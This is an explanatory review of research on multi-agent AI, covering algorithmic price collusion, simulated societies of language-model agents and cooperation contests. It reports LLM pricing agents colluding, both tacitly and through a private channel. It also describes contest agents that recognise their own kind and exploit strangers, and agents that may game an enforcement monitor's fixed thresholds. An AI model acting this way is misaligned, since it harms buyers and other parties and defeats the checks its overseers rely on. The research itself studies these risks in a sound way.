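Economists call a market where sellers compete by setting prices *Bertrand competition*. Suppose two shops buy the same product for 10 and sell it for 15. If one drops its price to 14.99, it gets all the customers. The other then has the same reason to undercut, and the price falls until it is close to 10. If the products differ a little, some customers stay with the more expensive seller, so the equilibrium price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, is above cost. A test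 for collusion should therefore compare prices with this equilibrium, since a price above cost is not evidence of collusion.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, gave this problem to Q-learning programs, which used the same basic method as the agents in the apple game. Each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. Each program chose among 15 prices after seeing both prices from the previous round. They measured success by the *profit gain*:

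Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is a firm's average profit, πᴺ is its profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is its profit at the monopoly price. A gain of 0 means full competition and a gain of 1 means perfect collusion. Across a wide range of settings, the programs ended with gains between 0.7 and 0.9. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to collude.

Economists generally reserve the word *collusion* for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding each other for keeping prices up and punishing price cuts. The programs might instead have charged high prices because they had failed to find a better strategy, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program responded by cutting its own price. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54 on average, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut.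 In most cases, both prices returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The punishment made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment worthwhile. When the programs were set to give little weight to later profits, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and up to 12 points of the remaining 16 could be an effect of rounding to the 15 permitted prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. These results are strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude in the economists' sense.

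However, the programs learned extremely slowly. With mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down, although prices began to rise much earlier. A company could hardly let a program experiment with its real prices for that long. The programs' learning was also specific to the partner they trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to slightly below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original time.

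### Language models need far fewer rounds

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices in the same market. In each of 300 rounds, an agent received the prices and its own profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and chose a price. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was a computer program. The agents could not exchange messages.

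The main experiment used GPT-4, which had passed a test of basic competence. As the only seller in a market, it found the best price in all three runs, while the four other models tested never did. Two competing GPT-4 agents consistently charged more than the competitive price.

In experiments by Fish and colleagues, the prices that agents set depended on a few words in the prompt. One version reminded the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged it to experiment and pointed out that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were much higher with the first version, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents with either prompt said yes every time they were asked whether undercutting sells more, so the prompts changed what the agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

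In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was 1.79. The table shows the average profits converted to the scale used for the Q-learning programs, which is possible because the two markets have the same costs and demand.

| Agents | Rounds played | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | Hundreds of thousands or more | 70–90% |
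| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 300 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profit | 300 | 43% |

In this comparison, language models raise profits no more than Q-learning does, but they need only a few hundred rounds and no training related to this market, even against an unfamiliar opponent. This removes the main practical reason to doubt that companies would ever use a program capable of such behaviour.

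The agents' plans to avoid price wars may be one reason for the high prices. Of more than 88,000 sentences in their plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of these were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and ran the next round again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, whereas sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Replacing the plan also erased the agent's other notes, but this cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive and monopoly prices, so plans to avoid price wars are only part of the explanation.

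The evidence for punishment is weaker than it was for Q-learning. Fish and colleagues observed ordinary play rather than forcing a price cut. They found that when a competitor's price was lower by 1, an agent's next price was lower by about 0.10 with the first prompt and 0.02 with the second. This fits a scheme of mild rewards and punishments. In another experiment, they told agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, which should make future punishment less of a deterrent, but prices stayed the same. This is a weak test because the instruction did not specify how much more the earlier profits were worth, but it does not support the idea that the agents were weighing punishment against immediate gain.

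Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as occurring whenever learning algorithms produce high prices without human design. Their agents clearly meet this definition, but it is less certain whether they collude in a stricter sense.

### What a private channel adds

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game with three to eight profit-maximising agents, which all paid the same wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

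The agent wrote that message in the first round, before a price war could have taught it that price cuts are costly, so it must have brought the idea from its earlier training. A Q-learning program, by contrast, learns this by cutting prices and losing profit. The obvious source of the agent's idea is text, since people have written a great deal about price wars, but companies also train their models with reinforcement learning and human feedback. Fish and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which part of training makes models avoid price wars. They also point out that future models may learn from court cases and published research about collusion, including their own paper.

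Collusion through the private channel is easier for regulators to deal with, because competition law mainly targets explicit agreements and the messages would be evidence of one. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny without a direct channel, using a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it gives neither the prices nor the number of runs.

### Telling matching prices from collusion

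Competition also produces matching prices when sellers have the same costs and sell the same thing. If every agent in Anthropic's game charged 10.01, customers would get an excellent deal, so the price level is the first thing to check.

Even if all the agents charged 15, they might not be colluding. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice when they face the same situation, as Anthropic found elsewhere in its report, so they could all arrive at 15 independently. They could also be poor at finding the most profitable price. The forced price cut that Calvano and colleagues used can separate these explanations. Suppose the experimenter makes one seller charge 14 for a single round:

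- If the sellers are colluding, the others cut their prices for a while and then return to 15, and the seller that charged 14 ends up with less profit overall.
- If they are competing, the others undercut 14 and prices keep falling towards 10.
- If they all chose 15 out of habit, the others stay at 15 and the seller that charged 14 keeps the extra profit.

Researchers could also tell the agents that the current round is the last, or remove their record of past prices. Prices should then fall if they depend on the threat of future punishment, but not if they are habitual.

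Such tests are difficult in a real market, such as the German petrol market, where an investigator usually sees only the prices. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a simulation. To test a language model, they would need the exact model version, the prompt and the agent's notes, because a sentence or two in the prompt can change the prices it sets. Asking the model whether it would collude would not be enough. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether using it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not.

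### Public rules in a Cournot market

In *Cournot competition*, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. If the price of a single product is P = 100 − Q/2, where Q is total output, and each unit costs 40 to make, then two firms in equilibrium produce 40 units each, the price is 60 and each firm earns 800. If they agree to produce only 30 each, the price rises to 70 and each earns 900. But a firm that breaks the agreement and produces 45 earns 1,012.50 if the other firm still produces 30, so the firms face a social dilemma.

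*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that, with two firms and two products, language-model agents divided the market, each firm concentrating on one product. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether rules could prevent this. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. Some agents had no rules, and others had a written ban on collusion in their prompts. A third group faced public rules enforced by a separate program, which watched the market for suspicious patterns, then issued warnings, fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, temporary suspensions.

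The design follows the deterrence condition pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability that collusion triggers a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the one-product example, colluding earns each firm an extra 100 per round, so if the chance of a sanction is one in four, S must be at least 400.

They sorted each run into one of five tiers, from 0 for no sign of collusion to 4 for severe collusion.

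| Rules | Average tier | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings, while the written ban had little overall effect and coincided with more collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents. Agents still tried to collude when the rules were enforced, and at least one received a warning or a penalty in 81 of those 90 runs. Contracts in the social-dilemma experiments also worked much better when software enforced them.

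These tiers measure how far the firms have divided the market, not what buyers pay. In the earlier study, each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. Competition alone would lead each firm to specialise somewhat, producing about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other, at a price of about 63. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that the agents in that study often settled near 80 and 5 instead. The market then looks almost completely divided, but total output of each product is 85, which gives a price of 57.50, lower than under ordinary competition.

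The enforcement program also checked for the same concentration and specialisation that define the tiers. An agent could therefore avoid fines, and improve the study's main result, by producing a more even mix without lowering its prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds. Total profits were about 16% lower than with no rules, but the fines account for part of that drop. A stronger test would compare the prices buyers paid under each set of rules and keep at least one measure of collusion out of the enforcement program.

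## Simulated societies of language-model agents

A simulated society leaves most of an agent's possible moves open, whereas in a payoff game or a price-setting market the experimenter fixes them. Its members live in a described place such as a town or a fishing village, talk to one another and remember what happened. When language models run the members, and often their surroundings too, researchers call the simulation a *generative agent-based model*. Such a model can show harms that start with a rumour, a promise or a local custom, which an experimenter would not have listed as moves, but it is harder to know what its results are evidence of.

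### A town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work with a simulation of Smallville, a town that looked like the computer game The Sims. GPT-3.5 ran all 25 inhabitants, each of which began with a paragraph about its job, character and acquaintances.

Memory was the main problem, because an agent soon accumulates more experience than the model can read at once. The scaffold therefore writes everything an agent perceives into a list of plain sentences, the *memory stream*, and picks out a few entries before each decision. It ranks the entries by a score:

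score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so it falls from 1 to 0.89 after a day and 0.43 after a week. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the memory forms. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8. To measure relevance, the software converts the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar the lists are. The scaffold then rescales all three scores to run from 0 to 1 and adds them. A recent but trivial memory might score 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and rank below an older one that scores 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.8.

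Agents with only a record of events made poor judgements. When the researchers asked Klaus, a student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he passed most often. *Reflection* was meant to improve such judgements. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold prompted the model for questions that the agent's last 100 memories could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and stored the model's conclusions as new memories. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

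*Planning* keeps an agent's behaviour sensible over a day. Without a plan, an agent named Klaus ate lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1. To plan, the model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides these into hour-long blocks and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes.

These parts work together in a single decision. At 4:56 pm on 13 February, the pharmacist John Lin is home early and sees his son Eddy taking a walk. The scaffold adds this observation to John's memory stream, then searches the stream for memories of John's relationship with Eddy and of what Eddy is doing. It retrieves that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk in the garden while thinking about music. The model receives a summary of these memories, a description of John, the time and the question of whether John should react. It outputs a suggestion that John ask about the composition. The scaffold rewrites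 the rest of John's plan and has the model write his first line: "Hey Eddy, how's the music composition project for your class coming along?" Eddy's scaffold then processes the question as a new event, using the same steps. John's decision alone took several calls to a language model, and simulating the town for two days cost thousands of dollars.

Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, Isabella and 12 other agents knew about it, and the researchers confirmed from the memory streams that none had made this up. Five of the 12 came. Of the seven who did not, three mentioned other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

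The agents also made mistakes that a resident would not, such as walking into an occupied one-person bathroom or a closed shop. They were too agreeable. Isabella rarely rejected a suggestion for her party, even a Shakespeare reading that did not suit her character. Park and colleagues suspect this came from training the model to follow instructions. If so, societies built on such models may look more cooperative than human ones for reasons unrelated to the situation under study.

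### Concordia and its Game Master

Smallville's designers had to draw the map and create its objects by hand. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes Concordia, a software library that needs much less of this work. One of its creators, Joel Leibo, also worked on the 2017 reinforcement-learning experiments. An agent states in a sentence what it is trying to do, such as "Alex makes breakfast", and a *Game Master* determines what happens. The Game Master, named after the player who narrates the world for the others in games like Dungeons & Dragons, is a language model with a memory.

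Each step has four parts:

1. The scaffold assembles short texts about the agent's goals, plans and circumstances, and the model writes an attempted action.
2. The Game Master compares the attempt with the state of the world and writes an *event statement* that says what happened.
3. It updates the *grounded variables*, which are quantities the experimenter wants to track exactly, such as money or votes. It rejects an action that breaks their rules, such as spending money the agent does not have.
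4. It sends an observation to each agent that could have noticed the event.

In simplified notation, the first two parts are

action ~ p(· | agent's situation)

event ~ p(· | state of the world, action)

where p is a language model and ~ means that the text is a random sample from it. Both the attempt and its result therefore depend on a model's judgement. In the apple game, by contrast, fixed code determined whether an apple grew back.

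Concordia's agents also have no reward to maximise. The model effectively answers three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person does in such a situation. This makes habits and social roles easy to simulate, but it leaves the researcher without a known goal to check an agent's behaviour against.

### Three purposes and three standards of success

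*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a later redesign that lets users choose how much freedom the Game Master has, from free invention to strict, hard-coded rules. Agents can act simultaneously, in turns or each at its own pace, which partly answers La Malfa and colleagues' complaint about environments without asynchronous interaction. The paper distinguishes three reasons for using the redesign.

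A fishing village simulated in Concordia could serve three different purposes. An *Evaluationist* wants to find out which agents manage the fishery best, so every agent must face comparable conditions and the score must be clear, but the village does not have to resemble a real one. Researchers ran a contest on Concordia in 2024 for this purpose. A *Dramatist* wants a good story, so the Game Master may send a storm on the night of a quarrel. A *Simulationist* wants to know how a real village would behave, and succeeds if the simulation reproduces the causes and outcomes found in real villages.

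The Dramatist's storm would spoil the other two projects because it would penalise whichever agent happened to be at sea and make storms follow quarrels more often than they do in reality. Vezhnevets and colleagues conclude that a single scenario cannot serve all three purposes equally well, although the same software can be used for each.

Most safety studies are evaluations of the agents themselves, even when they describe those agents as a society. If five agents overfish a simulated lake, the result is about those agents. A researcher would also need data on people to draw conclusions about fishing communities.

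### GovSim and the shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), partly funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation, evaluated language models in a village of this kind. In its platform, GovSim, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they privately choose how much to catch, see one another's catches and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Ordinary code does all the counting, and two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

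If the stock is h and the total catch is x, the lake recovers fully when

2(h − x) ≥ h, or x ≤ h/2

Each agent can therefore take 10 tons a month from a full lake, or 120 tons over a 12-month run. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they get nothing more. Even a selfish agent benefits from restraint if it can expect the others to hold back too.

Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained a resource for 12 months, and several emptied it in the first month every time. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs. The models tested were the leading ones in early 2024, so the failure rates are out of date, but the experiments on why groups failed are still useful.

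When the agents could not talk to each other, overuse rose by 22% among the four models that had succeeded most often. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of successful runs fell from 53% to 33%. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer began with a large catch and then cut back after discussions with the others. GPT-4o agents could restrain one another by talking, without the long training that the agents in the apple game needed.

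The evidence suggests that agents overfish because they fail to work out the consequences rather than because they are selfish. When Piatti and colleagues asked models individually how much to harvest, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30% of the time. Differences in how often models did so accounted for 92% of the variation in how long their groups survived.

The researchers therefore tried *universalization*, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, and each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units. However, the sentence included the sustainable amount, which many models could not calculate, so the improvement may have come from the number instead of the moral reasoning.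 Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some agents only the number and others only the question.

GovSim is still in use. For example, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in the same setting.

### From five agents to hundreds

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models write their strategies in advance to avoid a model call for every decision. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a computer program, which played without further calls. Developers could also read the program and reject it before anyone used it.

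The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that were either "collective" or "selfish", using several synonyms for each. They collected 9,216 programs for three games of 20 rounds: a public goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared resource. Players could not talk and learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

Some problems appeared only in larger groups, so a test with four agents would have missed them. Gemini's programs managed the shared resource well in groups of four, regardless of how many were selfish, but in groups of 64 they achieved only half the possible welfare even when all of them were collective.

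Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant defined by a model and an attitude. After every round of games, each user compared results with a random other user and was more likely to copy that user's choice of assistant if it had earned more. The table shows the final results, averaged over 100 simulations. On the welfare scale, 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% is the best.

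| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Willis and colleagues think small groups did better because some happen to consist entirely of collective agents, who earn a lot and are then copied by others. But the payoffs also contribute. In the public goods game, the software doubles each contribution and divides it among all players, so a contributor gets back half in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. A free-rider therefore gives up less in the larger group, and the experiment does not separate this from the effect of size alone. Many real resources, such as a server that thousands of assistants use, have the same feature.

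The programs cannot negotiate or revise their strategies, and the simulated users care only about payoffs. Willis and colleagues therefore treat the results as signs of risk rather than precise predictions.

OASIS can simulate social networks of up to a million users, which lets researchers study how information spreads or opinions polarise. A village of five is too small to show either. OASIS has also simulated the *herd effect* on Reddit, in which later users copy an early like or dislike. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports that the effect was stronger among the agents than among people, a bias that adding more agents does not correct if they all share it.

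### The debate over validation

The exaggerated herd effect is an error if OASIS is meant to represent Reddit's human users, but a useful warning if similar agents are going to post on Reddit themselves. Most of the debate about validation concerns how well the simulation represents humans.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which interacting agents represented people. Fifteen relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the behaviour was believable. Park and colleagues' main test was also subjective. They had 100 people rank agents' interview answers, and the full scaffold beat both simpler versions and answers written by paid workers. This is good evidence that memory, reflection and planning make characters more convincing, but not that news would spread the same way in a real town, because a language model's account of a process can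 be plausible and still wrong.

Most of the reviewed studies also ran their simulation only once. Five guests came to the party in Smallville, for example, but one run can't show how much attendance would vary if the simulation were repeated.

Larooij and Törnberg judge simulations by *operational validity*, meaning that the output is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to test a new way of ranking posts. Checking that the posts read like real ones is of little use, because the effect of the ranking depends on when and how users react to one another. Some platforms make more relevant comparisons. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that the platform AgentSociety compares its results with social indicators and large attitude surveys.

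Their deeper objection is that language models weaken both of the usual justifications for a simulation. One is careful calibration against real data, which is harder when the agents' behaviour comes from billions of opaque parameters. The other is simplicity. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is informative because it has few enough rules to make clear why neighbourhoods divide, whereas nobody can trace a language-model agent's behaviour in that way. The strategies that Willis and colleagues collected are a partial exception, because they are programs that a researcher can read, even though the researcher can't see why a model wrote them.

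Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, acknowledge many of these faults but consider them fixable. They list too little diversity, bias against particular groups, sycophancy, reasoning unlike that of people, and poor performance in unfamiliar settings. They cite a test on 70 experiments with representative American samples, in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects after correction for measurement error, compared with 84% for laypeople. In another study, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave the transcripts to a model. Its predictions of their survey answers were 85% as accurate as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier. Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm.

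This is strong evidence about simulated individuals, but it does not answer the criticism of simulated societies. The participants in those tests responded separately, whereas in a society one agent's output becomes another's input, so small errors can build up. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing individual components of a large simulation against human behaviour as a partial solution.

Vezhnevets and colleagues, who created Concordia, had already proposed in 2023 that the standard of evidence for a simulation should depend on its use, with less support needed for choosing what to study next than for guiding policy. They regard correct predictions about new real-world data as the best evidence, and agreement with existing theory as much weaker. They note that earlier simulations based on reinforcement learning, including the apple-harvesting experiment, often relied on the weaker kind,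 so the lack of validation partly predates language-model simulations. They also recommend varying details that should not matter, such as the wording of prompts, to check whether the result changes. By 2026, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* had called for such checks in its title.

### Identical members and unreliable narrators

Agents built on the same model tend to behave alike, even with different names and biographies. In one game that Anthis and colleagues describe, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the opponent's. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies that measured variation found less among models than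 among people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" problem and argues that it limits the claims a simulation can support.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) explains that all five agents in a GovSim run use the same model. They may agree on a catch because they negotiated well or because they all reason the same way. How much this matters depends on the setting a safety study is meant to represent. A uniform population is realistic if a company plans to run thousands of copies of one model. It could be badly misleading for an open marketplace with agents from many companies, since Huynh and colleagues found that even one different member can change the outcome.

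A Game Master, the model that narrates the world, can introduce its own errors. For example, when two fishers both try to take the last boat, a Game Master as agreeable as Smallville's residents may write that they decide to share. Both agents then remember an agreement that neither proposed, and the village looks more cooperative than its members are. Researchers cannot tell from the final outcome whether the cooperation came from the agents or the Game Master.

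GovSim avoids this problem for its fish stock because code calculates it. In Concordia, hard-coded rules can protect grounded variables in the same way, but only those the experimenter thought to include. For everything else, researchers could change the model behind the Game Master while keeping the agents fixed. If the level of cooperation changes, the original score did not measure the agents alone. Researchers could also have people check a sample of event statements against the state of the world.

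Safety researchers studying language-model agents do not have to show that the models behave like people, but the setting still matters. A model that empties a simulated lake may act differently when managing a company's use of a shared server, so researchers would have to repeat the test with that task and its tools.

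## From the Melting Pot contest to the Concordia Contest

Two contests at the NeurIPS conference tested how agents treat unfamiliar agents, which cannot be learned from a test where an agent plays only with copies of itself. The 2023 Melting Pot contest was about reinforcement learning, and the 2024 Concordia Contest was about language-model agents. Largely the same people organised both and kept the same basic test, so the contests allow an unusually close comparison of the two kinds of research.

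### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

The test comes from Melting Pot, the suite of small video games that *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced. Each *scenario* combines a *substrate* (the world's map, objects and rules) with a *background population* (the other agents that live there). Researchers can train the agents under test, called *focal* agents, in the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents meet the background population only in the test. Because the focal agents already know the substrate, a poor score suggests that they have trouble with unfamiliar partners.

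*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the ability to cope with such partners *social generalization*. The Q-learning programs that colluded on prices lacked it, because their profits initially collapsed when they faced a new opponent.

Scenarios come in two modes. In *resident* mode, focal agents outnumber background agents, and in *visitor* mode they are the minority. In the seven-player game Clean Up, for example, apples grow in an orchard only if someone cleans a nearby polluted river. Six focal agents and one free-riding bot would make a resident scenario, which tests whether the group's cooperation survives the free-rider. One focal agent among six bots that take turns cleaning would make a visitor scenario, which tests whether the agent can fit in with their existing custom. Some policies work in only one mode. Never cleaning, for instance, may do little harm if only one agent does it, but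 no apples grow if all seven do.

A scenario's score is the average reward of the m focal agents:

score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

The background agents' rewards do not count.

Reinforcement learning also produced the background agents. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) explains that the designers first trained a network to carry out particular behaviours on command. They then used short scripts to combine these behaviours into characters, such as a bot that cooperates until another player has defected on it twice and then always defects. The designers watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that did not behave as intended. This method saved so much human labour that the first version of Melting Pot already had about 85 scenarios.

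### The 2023 contest and its hand-written winner

The 2023 contest used four substrates.

| Substrate | Players | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 7 | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, then meet in pairs |
| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Players earn reward by claiming walls, and can break into other rooms and eliminate rivals |
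| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Players prefer different colours of berry, but berries ripen faster if one colour dominates |

More than 600 people took part. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for testing on 22 public scenarios. The 23 teams in the final faced 51 scenarios whose code and bots they had not seen, although they had received scores on a sample of 12. The organisers ran each final scenario 80 times and scaled the results so that a score of 1.0 matched the best earlier agent. Eight of the 23 teams beat that agent.

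The winning team used no learning. It wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them by watching how they performed. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots. They identified any neighbour that did not perform the sequence as a background agent and later hunted it down. In Clean Up, the team's agents lined up along a wall to find one another before dividing up the work.

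This recognition let focal agents cooperate with each other at the expense of strangers. Trivedi and colleagues describe a video in which two focal agents kill the only background agent and then share the territory. In another, background agents would clean the river once a focal agent started, so the focal agents started cleaning and then left to eat apples.

The scoring rule rewarded this behaviour. Suppose five focal and two background agents earn 10 each, for a score of 10 and a group total of 70. If the focal agents instead earn 12 each while the background agents get nothing, the score rises to 12 and the total falls to 60. The organisers had defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", but they ranked teams only on whether agents achieved their goals. High-scoring teams often left the background agents with low rewards, especially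 when the teams had written their agents' rules by hand.

Trivedi and colleagues had assumed that trained agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background agents, and had not anticipated hand-written agents. They concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have been a better safeguard. They also regretted averaging scores across substrates, because the top two teams excelled in a few and did very badly in others. Of the eight teams they analysed, the winner did worst in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where its rules gave priority to the tokens for defection.

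These failures are useful to safety research because they show that a test of cooperation can reward agents that favour their own group, even when the scenarios are hidden and the partners unfamiliar. The organisers discovered this only by looking at what happened to everyone else.

### Moving the test into language

In their report on the 2023 contest, Trivedi and colleagues announced a successor that would use language-model agents and Concordia, software for simulating societies. They listed nine organisers for the first contest, eight of whom also organised the second. The ninth, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, joined the second contest's advisory board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page.

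Language models can also play Melting Pot. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) tested a language-model agent on 30 Melting Pot evaluation scenarios alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning. But players in the 2023 contest could communicate only through movements and shots, so the contest could not test whether an agent keeps promises or persuades others. The Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS 2024, focused on these abilities.

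Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe the Concordia Contest's five text-based substrates in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

| Substrate | Situation |
|---|---|
| Haggling | Fruit merchants bargain over prices |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher pay and earning a wage that day |
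| State Formation | Village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders and need support at home |
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play games such as Stag Hunt and Chicken |

Every agent used the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team with more money could not win by using a better one. Entrants wrote only the scaffold. Smith and colleagues write an agent's policy as LLM(f(o)), where o is the agent's observation and f is the entrant's code that turns it into a prompt. The rules also capped the number of model calls per step. Differences between entries therefore came from their scaffolds.

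The organisers kept the division into substrate and background population, as well as the resident and visitor modes. They wrote background characters based on common human behaviour, such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperation that depends on what others do. They also gave each agent a name, memories and a personality that its designer did not know in advance, an arrangement they called a "veil of ignorance".

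The organisers addressed the loophole from 2023 by choosing situations in most of which an agent could do well only by finding gains for others too. The agent's own reward could then serve as a measure of cooperation. A few of the final scenarios had uncooperative partners, to check that agents would not let themselves be exploited. Choosing situations this way is a weaker safeguard than measuring the partners' welfare, because it depends on the organisers having spotted every profitable way to behave badly.

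Some teams again built agents that tried to recognise their own kind. Secret AIgent looked for copies of itself to cooperate with, and Sherlock changed its strategy when it thought possible colluders were present. They finished 20th and 23rd out of 26, so this approach worked far less well than it had in Melting Pot. The winning agent, by Taehun Cha of Korea University, looked for common ground between the other agents while also considering its own expected profit. The third-placed agent gave each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the smallest expected loss.

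### An apple seller in Fruitville

In one haggling scenario, for example, an entry called shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, a merchant with some bruised apples to sell to a customer called Linnea. At each turn, Gemma wrote what Maeve would say or do, and Concordia's Game Master determined the result.

Maeve admitted that the apples were bruised but suggested they would make a delicious pie. She then said she had paid two coins for each and would accept one and a half. Linnea would pay only one, so Maeve proposed one and a quarter, and they agreed.

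Smith and colleagues used a language model to describe each agent's style from the logs. It described Maeve as assertive, flexible and cooperative, but it is less clear whether she bargained well. If she really paid two coins, she lost three-quarters of a coin on each apple at her last asking price, though that may be better than being left with bruised fruit. She may also have been bluffing, or Gemma may have made up the figure. In another haggling game, a merchant called Ivy Mossheart failed to get a deal, yet the summary still listed strong interpersonal skills among her traits. Style ratings correlated with rewards across the contest, but a pleasant manner is weak evidence that an agent did well in any one game.

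### Ranking the agents

The contest drew 197 participants, who made 878 submission attempts, and 25 teams entered the final evaluation. The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the lowest possible result in its scenario and 1 the highest. The average was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005. This average shows where scores fell within the possible range, not how often agents cooperated, and the highest possible result may be out of reach with a stubborn partner. The standard error understates how much the average might change with a different set of scenarios. In one scenario, agents came close to 90% of the maximum, while in most they did relatively poorly.

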